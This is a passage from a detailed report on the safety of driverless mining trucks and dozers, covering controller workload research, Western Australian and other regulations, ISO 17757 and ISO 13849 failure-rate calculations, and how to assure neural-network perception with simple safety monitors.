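| The excavator could enter an active slot | An automatic stop if it does so, and a gap of at least two slots between crewed machines and a working dozer |
| The operator could call for a stop only by radio | A portable device that stops every dozer within 400 metres, carried by everyone who enters |
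| Nobody discussed where each dozer was | A point on the access ramp where operators must speak to the supervisor |
| The overview camera shared a screen with another system | A separate screen, and a check of the camera before work starts |

At 7 km/h, a dozer covers the five metres between the alert and the automatic stop in less than three seconds. A supervisor busy with another machine could hardly respond in that time, so the automatic stop provides the protection.

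The mine no longer requires banks of rock inside the zone. The banks kept disappearing, but they needed no electronics, whereas the new protection depends on working equipment. A broken sensor had already disabled one of the excavator's systems before the collision, so the mine added the new systems to its checks before each operation. It also allowed a 30-second override for moving a stopped dozer away, which people will need to use carefully.

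### How many machines one person can watch

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues call the supervisor's failure "entirely understandable", because people are very poor at watching for rare events. They distinguish between information that is available and information that a person perceives. A small picture in a side panel is available, but a supervisor diagnosing a fault may never look at it.

The number of machines per supervisor varies widely. This table divides an hour equally between them.

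| Machines | Number per person | Time for each machine per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Underground loaders at Northparkes | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Semi-autonomous dozers | Up to 4 | 15 minutes |
| Haul trucks, according to one controller | 25 on average | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| Haul trucks, Komatsu's figure | Up to 30 | 2 minutes |
| Haul trucks, CiDi's figure | Around 100 | 36 seconds |

At Northparkes, one person could control four loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and judged three to be best. Three is not a sensible limit for trucks, because a loader needs more attention while its operator fills the bucket by remote control. It is still useful evidence because the people doing the job compared the workloads. The truck figures show how many machines a person supervises, but not whether that number is safe.

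Truck controllers also can't spend the whole hour watching. "It doesn't stop; it's relentless," said a controller interviewed for *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University. The figure of 25 trucks comes from this controller, who remembered having 40 truck drivers able to think for themselves. By the time of the interview, one controller planned the work of 25 trucks, with help from a "builder", who maintains the virtual map.

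The work also comes in bursts. Pascoe and colleagues describe supervisors dealing with network outages, sliding trucks and broken-down machines while still monitoring the rest of the fleet. A common cause such as a storm can make several trucks slide at once, so a supervisor's average workload may not reflect the minutes when they are most likely to miss something.

### What controllers told researchers

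For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees face to face at one Western Australian mine, using open and closed questions, and looked for common themes in their answers. Much less of the work was truck driving, but employees now had to build virtual maps, clear objects that trucks had detected and call trucks into the loading area. They also had to improvise when something happened that the system's designers had not planned for.

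This is good evidence about the work automation leaves to people. It can't establish how often they make mistakes, and 25 people at one mine may not be typical of the industry.

The wider study is Chirgwin's *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021). Over six years she observed seven control rooms at four Australian coal and iron ore companies and informally interviewed more than 100 people. Some of the rooms ran crewed trucks and others driverless ones.

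In mine-site control rooms, it was not uncommon for controllers to go six hours without a break, even to use the toilet. Some went a whole shift, typically 12 hours, without one. Often nobody was available to take over. Several controllers fell asleep at their desks, although the company provided sleep pods. Breaks seemed to improve at one of the city control centres, but many controllers there had longer journeys home after a 12-hour shift.

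Chirgwin also listed 232 tasks involved in running a fleet. Controllers had some part in 122 and were directly responsible for 52, while no other role was directly responsible for more than 17. All the controllers she interviewed had to write manual reports on their shifts, even though the software recorded a lot of data. Several who had worked with both kinds of truck had expected automation to make the job easier but found that it increased their workload.

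Chirgwin had worked as a controller, including five months during the study. She acknowledges that this could bias her observations, and checked them against interviews, company audits and earlier research. Her experience probably also helped her notice things that controllers had stopped mentioning. A more serious limitation is that she doesn't report how many shifts went without breaks, or compare error rates between tired and rested controllers.

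In Chirgwin's study, 38 of 50 controllers reported health problems such as migraines, poor sleep, weight gain and urinary infections. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these problems the job caused, and Chirgwin does not claim a direct link. Most controllers also said they liked their work.

Still, the staffing problem is credible, because Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard similar accounts elsewhere. An experienced Australian trainer told them that "burn-out is a big thing" for controllers. Mines struggle to recruit enough controllers, so the ones they have must do more work and are more likely to quit. The shortage also makes it harder to release people for training.

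### Missed calls, ignored alarms and lost cues

Controllers receive requests by radio, by telephone and from people in the room. A worker in the pit can't tell whether the controller is busy with someone else. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller receive a second radio call while he was still handling the first in the software. He complained that the callers didn't listen to one another, and then had to ask the second caller to repeat the request.

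At Wilpinjong, radio traffic delayed a call to stop a dozer that was already hitting someone's machine. A portable stop device is much better than a radio call for this because the user doesn't have to wait for a free channel or for someone to answer.

Alarms can also fail because there are too many of them. The loaders at Northparkes initially produced many fault messages that were useful to engineers setting up the system but irrelevant to daily work, and operators had to acknowledge every one. They grew so used to the messages that, at least once, an operator failed to react to a critical error, with potentially serious consequences. The mine then cut the number of messages.

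This evidence comes from underground loaders, so it doesn't show how often truck controllers ignore alarms. But the same problem could easily happen in a truck control room, and adding another alarm after each incident might make it worse. A safety assessment should include how many alarms a controller receives in a shift and how many need action.

A remote supervisor also loses cues that a driver gets. Loader supervisors can't feel a rough tunnel floor, and people in the industry suggested that they may therefore let the machines run fast enough to need extra maintenance. One operator partly made up for the lost cues by noticing when the camera shook as the bucket touched the ground, which helped him judge when he had lowered it far enough.

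Better displays can give remote supervisors some of the information they lack. In dozer trials, operators took longer to complete a standard task by remote control than from the cab. Picture quality affected their performance most, and reproducing the dozer's movement brought no further benefit. A newer dozer workstation adds views from above and from the side. These would help a supervisor keep track of several dozers, but would not show an excavator that the system couldn't locate.

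Controllers can also create hazards by overriding the system. At Jimblebar they sometimes had to tip a truck's load into the crusher remotely, and trucks still tipped their loads when the crusher's light was red. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe another case where a software error let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a load at a closed crusher. A safety assessment that counts only the accidents a controller might prevent will therefore overstate the benefit of remote supervision.

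### The case for moving people to a control room

Taking people out of machines improves safety beyond haul trucks. At one underground mine, a rockfall buried and destroyed a drill that was running without an operator beside it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the operator's absence probably prevented a death. Bulldozers on coal stockpiles can sink into the pile and bury their drivers, so taking the driver out removes a serious danger, as well as years of exposure to vibration and dust.

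The company figures from Rio Tinto and BHP have weaknesses, but they cover real fleets and their controllers, so they already include some of the effects of overwork. If tired controllers had cancelled out the benefits of automation, the companies would probably not have seen such large improvements.

None of this is evidence that a supervisor can protect the people still in the pit. A driver in the dozer at Wilpinjong might not have seen the excavator either, but would almost certainly have felt the impact and stopped in less than 14 seconds.

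A supervisor may provide little protection against a sudden hazard. Suppose the supervisor divides attention equally between three dozers and always stops the one on the main screen if it is about to hit something. That would prevent about one in three sudden collisions. With 25 trucks, it would prevent one in 25. An alarm that directs the supervisor to the right machine could improve these odds, and a fault elsewhere could make them worse.

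A supervisor is more useful when there are minutes to act. For example, a supervisor can slow trucks before a storm arrives, or speak to everyone nearby before releasing trucks that have halted. For dangers that develop in seconds, the machine needs an automatic stop, and people nearby need one they can trigger themselves.

If a company wants a certifier to count a supervisor's quick reactions as a safeguard, the certifier could ask it to measure them, whether the machines are trucks or robots with remote operators. The company could simulate emergencies without warning during ordinary shifts, including in the last hours of a night shift and while another machine has a fault. The results would show how often the supervisor responds in time and how many machines one person can supervise before that rate falls.

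## Western Australia's rules and those of other mining jurisdictions

A regulator can't observe every truck or test every controller, so it relies on each mine to show that its safeguards work. Western Australia therefore authorizes a mine and its operator to run a driverless fleet, rather than approving a model of truck.

### The 2015 code

The Department of Mines and Petroleum wrote the state's code of practice with mine operators and equipment manufacturers. The work took 18 months, according to Engineering News' *WA introduces world's first code of practice for autonomous mining*. The companies knew the machines best but had an interest in keeping the rules flexible.

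In the code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" a recommended action. Most of the provisions specific to driverless machines use "should", so an operator can depart from them without breaking the law. But an inspector can cite the code in a notice ordering a mine to improve or stop. After an accident, an operator that had used another method would probably have to explain in court why that method was at least as safe.

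The department's overall benchmark is that a driverless operation should be at least as safe as one could reasonably expect a crewed operation to be, even when the trucks lose contact with the control system. This aim is sensible but hard to check, because the published comparisons of crewed and driverless trucks are unreliable. A mine that is replacing its drivers can at least compare the new fleet with its own earlier record, provided it counts incidents the same way before and after, but a new mine has no earlier record to use.

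### Builders and operators

The code divides responsibility between system builders, who design, make, supply or install the system, and system operators, who use and maintain it. A mining company that develops its own system is both.

Builders should help with the site's first risk assessment, specify how the system will perform and which standards it meets, and provide the information needed to maintain it. Operators should write the working procedures, consult and train their workers, and ask for advice if anyone changes the system after it enters service. Everyone on site, including people who never work with the trucks, should learn about the hazards.

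Some equipment is not clearly the responsibility of either the builder or the operator. For example, a mine may supply the radio network that the builder's trucks depend on. The department expects the builder to specify what the network must do and the operator to audit whether it does so. Otherwise, each could assume that the other had checked.

Builders should also tell operators about residual risk, the risk that remains after the builder's own safeguards. For instance, if a truck detects obstacles poorly in reverse, the mine needs to know so it can keep people away from reversing areas. The operator then includes the risk in the site's safety plan. This depends on the builder being candid, but mines have told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that manufacturers explain little about what their software updates change.

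### The site plan

The project management plan applied these duties to one mine. It had to cover the boundaries, training, emergency arrangements, backup systems, maintenance, the control room and every task people would do inside the autonomous zone. The department advised companies to start with something small and simple and build up gradually.

Testing had to relate to the system the mine would actually run. The department recommended recording which version each test covered and repeating acceptance tests after a change.

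The plan also had to explain how the mine would control each risk. Safety engineers rank controls by how little they depend on people behaving correctly. Removing a hazard is best, followed by engineering it out, while procedures and protective clothing come last. The department gave these examples for driverless mining:

- Avoid the risk, for example by stopping work in bad weather.
- Remove its source, for example by giving people another route around the trucks.
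- Make an incident less likely, for example by letting only authorised people use certain functions.
- Make an incident less harmful, for example by lowering the speed.

The mine should also have backups, such as systems that fail to a safe state, to limit the damage if something goes wrong despite these controls. By this ranking, Wilpinjong's automatic stop is better than its earlier rule against entering an active slot, because the stop works even if the excavator's operator doesn't know where the dozers are.

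### Risks the department foresaw

An appendix to the code lists risks that mines should consider. Several of them later led to incidents in Western Australia.

| Risk listed in 2015 | Later incident |
|---|---|
| A machine slides or skids out of control | An empty truck slid on an overwatered ramp in July 2017 |
| Human error sends a machine into an unauthorised area | A drill rig followed an incorrect boundary towards a crewed rig in May 2018 |
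| Manual work in the autonomous zone conflicts with the traffic | A worker drove a restarted truck into another's path in October 2018 |
| People approach or check a machine that has failed | Two trucks drove off as operators were boarding in December 2019 |

The appendix also mentions restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it, which is close to what happened at Goonyella, Queensland, in 2023.

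The department anticipated the risks well, but a mine could copy the whole appendix into its risk register without controlling them. Its operators could still be unable to tell whether a stationary truck might move.

The code's definition of a safe state could have helped with that problem. A machine is in a safe state, whether running or shut down, when a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". In December 2019, the trucks were standing still but were not in a safe state by this definition, because continuing their last command meant driving off with someone beside them.

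### What changed in 2022

On 31 March 2022, a new work health and safety law replaced the safety parts of Western Australia's 1994 mining act, according to Mining Magazine's *New work health and safety regulations for WA mining industry*. The new law follows a national model that every other state and territory except Victoria already used.

Every mine must now have a mine safety management system before it starts operating. This system links the mine's policies, plans and procedures so that together they cover every risk. Mining Magazine's *WA launches code of practice for mine safety* (2022) describes it as setting outcomes for a mine to achieve instead of prescriptive rules, because hazards vary from site to site.

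Roads where mobile machines work also need their own management plan because they count as a principal mining hazard, meaning one that could reasonably kill several people. Under the Government of Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022*, the plan must consider how "externally-controlled plant", which includes driverless trucks, interacts with other machines and with people on foot.

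The route to permission changed as well.

| | Under the 2015 code | Under the 2022 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What the mine submits | A project management plan, or an addendum to one | A notice of a high-risk mining activity |
| When | When opening a driverless mine or introducing driverless machines to an existing one | Before introducing externally controlled mobile machines or substantially changing them |
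| What allows work to begin | The department's approval of the plan | Acknowledgement of the notice and the end of a 45-day wait |

WorkSafe WA, the current regulator, reviews the notice and can shorten or waive the wait. The notice counts as acknowledged after 45 days unless WorkSafe tells the mine in writing that the notice is incomplete or that WorkSafe needs more time. A fleet can therefore begin work without an official signing an approval.

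According to the Government of Western Australia's *Notification of high risk mining activity*, the mine must carry out the activity as the notice specifies. It must also give a copy of the notice to the workers' health and safety representatives, who can compare the description with what they see in the pit. How much protection the 45 days provide depends on whether the regulator has enough people who understand the software.

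What counts as a "substantial change" could become contentious as more of the trucks' behaviour is learned. If every retraining of a neural network counted, a supplier that updated its network monthly would face a 45-day wait each time unless the regulator waived it. If no retraining counted, a mine could end up running a very different system from the one described in its notice.

### An old code and a new one

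By early 2024 the state was reviewing the 2015 code to reflect the new law and newer technology, chief inspector of mines Martin Ralph told Australia's Mining Monthly. The review does not appear to have produced a replacement by August 2026. The regulator's web page for the code, last updated in February 2025, still describes the code's aims in terms of the 1994 act. The Mining and Petroleum Advisory Committee's *Communique* (2025) covers work on codes for traffic, emergencies and fly-in fly-out workers, but doesn't mention a new one for autonomous mining.

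*Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code issued by the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety in August 2026, gives driverless machines less than two of its 109 pages and refers readers to the 2015 code for details. Much of that text comes almost word for word from the 2015 code, but it replaces the project management plan with the high-risk notice. Mines therefore still use the 2015 code for its engineering advice but have to ignore its instructions on how to apply.

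In the new pages, the department tells companies to consider how overwatered roads can lead to lost traction and emergency braking, and how people can safely reach and recover driverless vehicles. It doesn't say which incidents prompted these additions, but they closely match the July 2017 slide and the December 2019 boarding near miss.

Other parts of the 2026 code apply to all mine traffic and fill gaps in the older code. Mines should have procedures for heavy rain, lightning and fog, and for inspecting roads before reopening them. The distance between vehicles must exceed the measured stopping distance of the worst-braking vehicle when it is fully laden, on bald tyres, and travelling downhill at maximum speed on a wet road. This distance allows for a driver's reaction time, which could be replaced by the processing delay for a driverless truck.

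An operator must also consider collision-avoidance equipment or explain why it hasn't. This is close to the "why not?" question that the New South Wales regulator recommended after Wilpinjong. Under this rule, an operator would find it harder to leave a decision like the one at that mine unexamined.

### Queensland, New South Wales and overseas

Queensland's law makes coal mine operators responsible for managing the risks of their own operations, and the regulator audits their systems and procedures. Jacques le Roux, the chief inspector of coal mines, said safety notices and monthly periodicals also help educate the industry. An audit can check what a mine does in practice, which a plan written beforehand cannot show. But if the first audit happens after the trucks have started work, it may be too late to prevent an early accident.

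New South Wales has a notification scheme similar to Western Australia's. It lets the regulator review the planning and controls for listed high-risk activities, and notice periods vary by activity (NSW Resources, *High risk activities notification*). For some activities, the operator must attach the relevant parts of its safety management system to the notice (NSW Resources, *Notifying the Regulator of a high risk activity*, 2022). Whether a driverless fleet needs a notice depends on the regulation's list for that class of mine. Western Australia developed its code on safety management systems from New South Wales publications.

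The Global Mining Standards and Guidelines Group, an industry body based in Canada, replicated the 2015 code in its guidance, according to Australia's Mining Monthly.

Public incident reporting varies widely between countries. British Columbia's weekly summary described the truck that left its lane in early 2025 as driverless, but MSHA's summary of the fatal US collision in July 2026 leaves unclear whether the second truck had a driver. A compulsory yes-or-no entry for whether a machine was driverless would be easy to add and make such reports far more useful. China has most of the world's driverless trucks, so detailed public reports from there could provide most of the lessons.

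### How one mine's incident reaches another

A public report is useful to other mines because they often run the same trucks and software. A mine that has never had a truck drive off while someone was boarding can read about the December 2019 incident and check its own procedures. The 2015 code lists regulators' safety alerts and manufacturers' bulletins among the ways to identify hazards.

This only works if mines report the right events. Under the 2015 code, a mine had to report any truck that failed to change speed or direction on command, and any collision, even one that only damaged property. Other events, like near misses, were only potentially reportable. A mine had to report an unexpected switch between autonomous and manual mode only if its manager thought the switch could lead to harm, so two managers could have handled the same event differently.

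The 2022 rules seem to leave less to the manager's judgment. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, mines must notify the regulator of serious incidents, such as deaths, and of lesser ones that could have caused serious harm. A rise in reported incidents after March 2022 might therefore come from the new rules rather than from less safe trucks.

Publication can also be slow. The detailed report on the boarding near miss appeared in May 2021, about 17 months after the incident. Other mines could have been using the same boarding procedure throughout that time. A short warning published before the full analysis would reach them sooner.

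### Whether the law should set specific rules

Peter O'Loughlin, a senior Western Australian mines inspector who helped put the state's rules into practice, told a mining conference that regulators should not prescribe detailed requirements. He favours a risk-based approach, in which each mine identifies its own risks and shows how it controls them, because this lets the technology keep developing.

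The Wilpinjong mine's experience supports his argument. A law written for its first dozers might have required the mine to keep maintaining the rock banks it later gave up, even though they were a poor barrier.

After the Goonyella collision, Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union argued that Queensland's statute needed updating for driverless machines. The timing supports his argument, because the collision happened more than two years after Western Australia published its report on a similar hazard, trucks that moved off when their hold cleared. A legal requirement for a person to confirm that the area is clear before any truck restarts would have applied to every Queensland mine, whether or not its managers had read the report.

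Hill's broader proposal, that no vehicle should operate with a worker on the ground "in the area", would be harder to write into law because "the area" would need a definition. Defining it as the whole pit would stop haulage whenever someone climbed down from an excavator, while limiting it to a few metres around the truck would do little to protect someone walking towards it.

Risk-based regulation can include fixed requirements. Western Australia's 2026 traffic code, for example, specifies underground ventilation of at least 0.05 cubic metres of air per second for each kilowatt of diesel engine power. A fixed number works because diesel fumes are much the same hazard in every mine. Restarting after a lost signal is also a hazard that driverless fleets share, and it has a known remedy. It therefore suits a fixed rule better than road layout or speed, which depend on the site.

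Some researchers also criticise the 2015 code for neglecting human factors, meaning how people notice, decide and tire when they work with machines. The text largely supports this criticism. Under the code, mines should assess how people interact with the system and respond to alarms, but it gives little advice on how. It also excludes remote operations centres, although Rio Tinto supervises its trucks from one in Perth. The 2026 code adds "management of human factors" to its list of risks without explaining what that involves.

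Neither code limits how many trucks one controller may supervise or how long a controller may work without a break. The state's general duties on fatigue still apply, but an inspector who found that a controller had worked six hours without a break would have no specific limit to enforce.

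## ISO 17757 and the proof asked of the control system

Western Australia leaves most of the engineering of driverless trucks to the companies that build them. The main international standard for that engineering is ISO 17757. In September 2014, while the standard and the state's 2015 code were both still drafts, the code's working group held a joint workshop with the ISO committee to keep the two consistent, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum.

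The current edition of ISO 17757 is *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It has nearly the same clauses as the withdrawn first edition of 2017, plus one on conformity assessment and an 11-page form for checking a machine against the requirements. In Alberta, Canada, a mine that wants approval for driverless trucks must submit a letter from the manufacturer stating that the trucks comply with ISO 17757, along with brake and steering test results.

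### Starting from people's tasks

ISO 17757 requires a risk assessment that follows ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery. The designer works out how people will use and might misuse the machine, identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and then removes the hazard or reduces the risk. ISO 12100 defines a hazardous situation as one in which a person is exposed to a hazard, so the designer has to list the tasks people do around the machine as well as the machine's own operations.

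For a haul truck, those tasks include refuelling, cleaning the lidar and boarding the truck after it has stopped. A designer who considered only loading, hauling and tipping would miss these. ISO 12100 also calls for designers to draw on the experience of people who have used similar machines. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that this experience now exists for many driverless mining machines, whereas the maker of a new kind of robot may have no experienced users to consult.

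ISO 17757 leaves most of the limits to this assessment, so its quality matters a great deal. The assessment determines how accurate a truck's position data must be and how good its perception must be. Even a safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptable under the assessment. This flexibility lets one standard cover both surface trucks and underground loaders, but two compliant trucks could differ widely in how reliably they detect a person. A certifier therefore needs to read the assessment as well as the manufacturer's letter.

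### Stops, lights and brakes

Under ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), people must be able to stop every machine from a safe distance. A control room needs an all-stop, which halts every machine under its operator's control. If the risk assessment shows a need, the mine must also have a portable device that halts every machine within a set range. After either stop, the machines must stay still until an operator acts. This last rule appears to cover only stops that a person orders, so it would not have kept the trucks from driving off during boarding in December 2019.

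The recommended mode lights are flashing blue for autonomous and flashing green for manual. The green light ensures that a working truck always shows at least one light, so a truck with no light has a fault. A machine also needs a way to show that it is in approach mode, in which it will not move unless somebody on board acts. A worker should look for that signal before climbing aboard.

The brake test for autonomous machines starts when the brake system receives the command, whereas the test for crewed machines starts when the driver presses the pedal. The autonomous result therefore leaves out the time the truck takes to detect an obstacle and decide to stop. A mine that used the brake test alone to set distances between vehicles would make them too short.

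ISO 17757 also requires the system to adapt to changing weather and road conditions within stated limits, but allows human operators to make the adjustments. A system can therefore comply even if it depends on a human controller to slow the trucks in the rain.

### When the truck's information is wrong

Several clauses cover what a machine should do when it can no longer rely on its own information or equipment. The table below combines the 2017 text with Haight and Burgess-Limerick's account of the 2019 edition.

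| Problem | Example | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate or missing position data | The truck's heading is wrong | Detect the problem and maintain a safe state |
| Inaccurate map | Someone loaded an old version | Monitor the map's validity and maintain a safe state |
| Inadequate perception | Dirt covers a sensor | Detect the problem, maintain a safe state and tell the supervisor |
| Steering fault | One electronic part of the steering controller fails | Maintain a safe state |
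| Power failure | The alternator stops charging the battery | Keep enough reserve power to stop and shut down in an orderly way |
| Communications failure | A command arrives late | Maintain safe operation |

A truck can detect bad position data by comparing several sensors. If the satellite receiver shows the truck jumping three metres sideways in a tenth of a second, while the wheel and motion sensors show it driving straight ahead, the satellite reading is almost certainly wrong. The truck must have enough independent sensors to stay safe when one positioning method fails.

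Map errors are harder to detect because the truck needs an independent measurement of the ground. ISO 17757 also notes that a machine may be unable to respond to a sudden change in the terrain, which leaves the mine to manage that risk. Even a valid map doesn't protect people who cannot see what it contains. In the 2014 water-cart collision, the junction was in the trucks' software, but nothing on the ground marked it.

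Perception is the most difficult case. A truck can detect a dirty lidar because fewer pulses return, but it may have no sign of the error if its classifier confidently labels a crouching person as a tyre. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list misclassification among the errors that ISO 17757 covers, and the standard also requires the system to detect when its perception is inadequate. For a learned classifier, a manufacturer can set that requirement far more easily than it can show that the classifier meets it.

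### How often a stop function may fail

The safety-related parts of the control system must also reach an appropriate performance level. For this, ISO 17757 refers manufacturers to several functional-safety standards, including ISO 13849, which has five levels, each a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure stops the safety function from working, such as when a valve sticks and keeps the brakes from coming on. A valve that sticks with the brakes on doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

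| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

In ISO 13849, the performance level a safety function needs depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury would be serious and people could hardly avoid it, frequent exposure requires level e and rare exposure requires level d. A mine that keeps people off its haul roads may therefore be able to justify a lower level than a company whose robot works among people all day.

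Suppose a truck's stop function consists of a radar, a logic unit that decides when to brake, and a brake valve. All three have to work, so the function's failure rate is roughly the sum of theirs.

| Part | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Radar | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logic unit | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Brake valve | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Whole stop function | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is within level d. If a truck runs for 6,000 hours a year, its stop function will fail dangerously about once in 300 years, so a fleet of 50 would have one such failure about every six years. The failure hurts somebody only if the truck has to stop for a person before anyone finds the fault.

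If the manufacturer chooses a cheaper valve with a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the total rises to 1.45 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. A better radar cannot bring the system back to level d, because the valve alone exceeds the limit for that level.

A second valve could return the function to level d. If each valve has a failure rate of λ and the mine tests both every T hours, independent failures will disable both at an average rate of about λ²T. With λ at 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every 1,000 hours, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But dirty hydraulic oil might jam both valves together. If 2% of failures affect both, the shared rate is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 17 times higher. The whole function still reaches level d, at about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but most of the remaining risk from the valves comes from shared causes. The level under ISO 13849 therefore also depends on how the parts are arranged,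 how many faults the system detects by itself and what the designers have done about shared causes.

### Errors without a broken part

This arithmetic works well for parts that break in known ways. A manufacturer can run hundreds of valves until they fail, count the dangerous failures and use the result to predict how the next valve of that design will behave.

Mining machines once used hardwired relays, whose logic an engineer could follow on a diagram. Sammarco, Kohler and colleagues describe in *Safety Issues and the Use of Software-Controlled Equipment in the Mining Industry* how programs replaced those relays and raised new safety concerns. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, classes such failures as systematic and notes that they "cannot usually be quantified".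 Engineers instead try to prevent them by writing down each requirement, tracing it to the code and testing it.

A neural network makes this method much harder to use, because it contains no written rule that an engineer could trace to the requirement "recognise a person". The network can also be wrong when every part works and the code has no errors, perhaps because its training images included very few people crouching beside tyres. The computer's performance level indicates how often the computer fails, but not how often the network makes mistakes. Running the same network on two computers would protect against a hardware fault, but both copies would mistake the same person for a tyre.

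The hourly rate of such mistakes also depends heavily on where the machine works. Suppose a network misses one person in 10,000. On a haul road where a truck meets someone on foot once in 1,000 hours, it would miss 10⁻⁷ people per hour, which looks like level d or e. A robot with the same network in a busy corridor might meet 100 people an hour and miss one every 100 hours. Most of the difference in safety would come from the mine's access rules, so the manufacturer could not quote the mine's rate for the corridor.

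A 2020 white paper by manufacturers and mining companies concluded that the methods of IEC 61508 and ISO 19014, the functional-safety standard for earth-moving machines, cannot be used to analyse "non-deterministic" perception systems. The term is slightly misleading, because a trained network normally produces the same output each time it processes the same image. These systems are difficult to analyse because their output for a new image is hard to predict.

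The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) also calls existing functional-safety standards unsuitable for designing systems such as obstacle detection. But it excludes machine learning from its scope and refers readers to the 2020 white paper. That paper recommends adding STPA, the method that starts from unsafe control actions. STPA can help engineers find situations where a wrong label would be dangerous, but it does not measure how often the network will produce one. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses the right problem because it covers harm from the limits of sensors and algorithms when nothing has failed. A manufacturer still needs test results to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

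### A simple monitor around a complex controller

Another approach is to base the safety claim on a separate, simpler system. *Mining Automation Real-Time Control System Architecture Standard Reference Model (MASREM)* (Albus, Quintero and colleagues, 1989) recommended this for mining machines. Its design, sponsored by the US Bureau of Mines, was adapted from a control system for robots and machine tools in a machine shop.

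The proposed safety system would keep the machine out of "forbidden volumes" in both physical space and state space. A forbidden volume in physical space could be the air beyond the edge of a tip. State space includes conditions such as speed, so engineers could allow 40 km/h on a dry, level road but forbid it on a wet ramp. The safety system would run continuously, even while a person was driving the machine remotely. It could use the control system's model of the world but would also keep its own, updated from redundant sensors. The two systems would regularly test each other and compare what they observed with what they had predicted.

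Albus and colleagues gave the separate world model only two paragraphs, but it addresses a weakness that later incidents exposed. In May 2018 a driverless drill rig drove towards people because someone had given it the wrong boundary. A monitor that used the same boundary would not have stopped the rig, but one that could detect people or crewed rigs with its own sensors might have.

Engineers now often call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, drives the machine. A much smaller program checks a few rules and switches to a simple backup, such as braking, if the machine is about to break one. Because the program is small, engineers can test it thoroughly or even prove mathematically that it follows its rules.

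The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still prevent harm. When a truck approaches a boundary, the monitor must trigger the brakes before the remaining distance falls below the stopping distance. In the earlier example of a truck on a level road at 40 km/h, the stopping distance was 24 metres with good grip and 43 on a slippery surface. If the engineers assume good grip and the road is slippery, the truck will stop about 19 metres past the boundary. The proof would still be correct, because it covered only the assumed grip. The mine would need to measure the grip reliably, or assume the worst grip and run its trucks more slowly.

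The radar, logic unit and valve in the earlier example could form such a monitor. A certifier could then give the stop function a performance level without a failure rate for the neural network, provided the network could not disable or override the monitor. The level would cover broken parts but not detection, so the manufacturer would still have to test whether the radar detects people in time.

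This approach works best when simple sensors can measure the danger. A monitor could limit a robot arm's speed or how hard it presses on someone. It would be much less useful for stopping a robot from handing a patient the wrong tablets, because recognising that mistake requires some of the understanding the robot lacks.

### Changing the software

Mines have good reason to retest each update at length. Suppliers tell them little about it, and it can invalidate tests of the earlier version. The Global Mining Guidelines Group also notes that systematic failures can often appear after an upgrade.

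The group's guideline, which is voluntary, describes a more orderly process:

- Before installing an update, the mine assesses its likely effects and adds any new situations to the test plan.
- If the supplier initiated the change, it takes part in the testing.
- The mine records the version number, the build date and who verified the software, and limits who may change it.
- Afterwards, the mine monitors safety indicators, which the system should generate automatically where possible.
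- The mine keeps a way to return to the previous version.

A neural network's version number does not describe how its behaviour has changed. A supplier could show this by running the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and listing every case in which the old one would have braked and the new one would not. It could also run the new version on working trucks without letting it control them, and compare its decisions with those of the version driving. Neither comparison would reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the supplier would also need tests in which it knows the right answer.

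A separate monitor could reduce retesting. If the supplier retrained the network without changing the monitor, its sensors or the brakes, the stop function's performance level would still apply. But the mine would have to check that the new network didn't drive in a way that made the monitor's braking unsafe, for example by taking bends faster.

Legal responsibility for software can be unclear too. British Columbia's mining code requires anyone who enters commands or information into an autonomous system to do so in a way that keeps the system safe. The province's guideline applies this duty to people who survey the work area, assign tasks and restart trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that it is unclear whether the duty extends to the people who wrote the software.

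### Whether reliable parts make a safe whole

The October 2018 ramp collision showed that reliable parts don't rule out accidents, even in a system without neural networks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick criticise ISO 17757's list of failure modes for neglecting such cases. They also object that the standard, like the Western Australian code, does not treat an understanding of human behaviour as essential to risk assessment.

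Under ISO 19014, a warning that needs an immediate response from the operator cannot have a performance level, because its effect depends on how the person reacts. This is sensible, since nobody can reliably estimate a driver's failure rate per hour. But by the same reasoning, the calculation would exclude the screen that was the water-cart driver's only warning in 2014.

Gareth Topham, then Rio Tinto's principal for functional safety, defended the discipline to International Mining. He said that people in mines deal with unexpected situations every day, so a company that replaces a person with a technical control has to confirm that it is reducing the risk as much as it reasonably can. That is a good argument for calculating failure rates, because an unreliable brake is dangerous no matter how carefully a company has studied its workers.

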